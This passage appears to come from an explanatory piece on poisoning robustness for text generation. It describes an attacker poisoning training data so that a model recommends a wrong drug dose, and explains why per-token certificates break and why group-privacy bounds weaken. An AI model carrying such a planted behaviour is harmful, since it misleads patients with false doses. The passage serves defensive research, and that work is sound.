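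Generated text poses a further problem for certificates. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) considers an attacker who wants a model to recommend a dose of 2.3 g instead of 2.2 g. A developer might try to certify each token separately with Deep Partition Aggregation, which takes a vote among models trained on separate parts of the data. But the certificate for one token holds only if all the earlier tokens stay the same, so an attacker who changes one of them invalidates the later certificates. The group privacy formula avoids this problem because the event in step 1 can be a whole reply that contains the wrong dose. Even so, ε = 2 gives no useful limit for that event once an attacker controls more than a few sequences.
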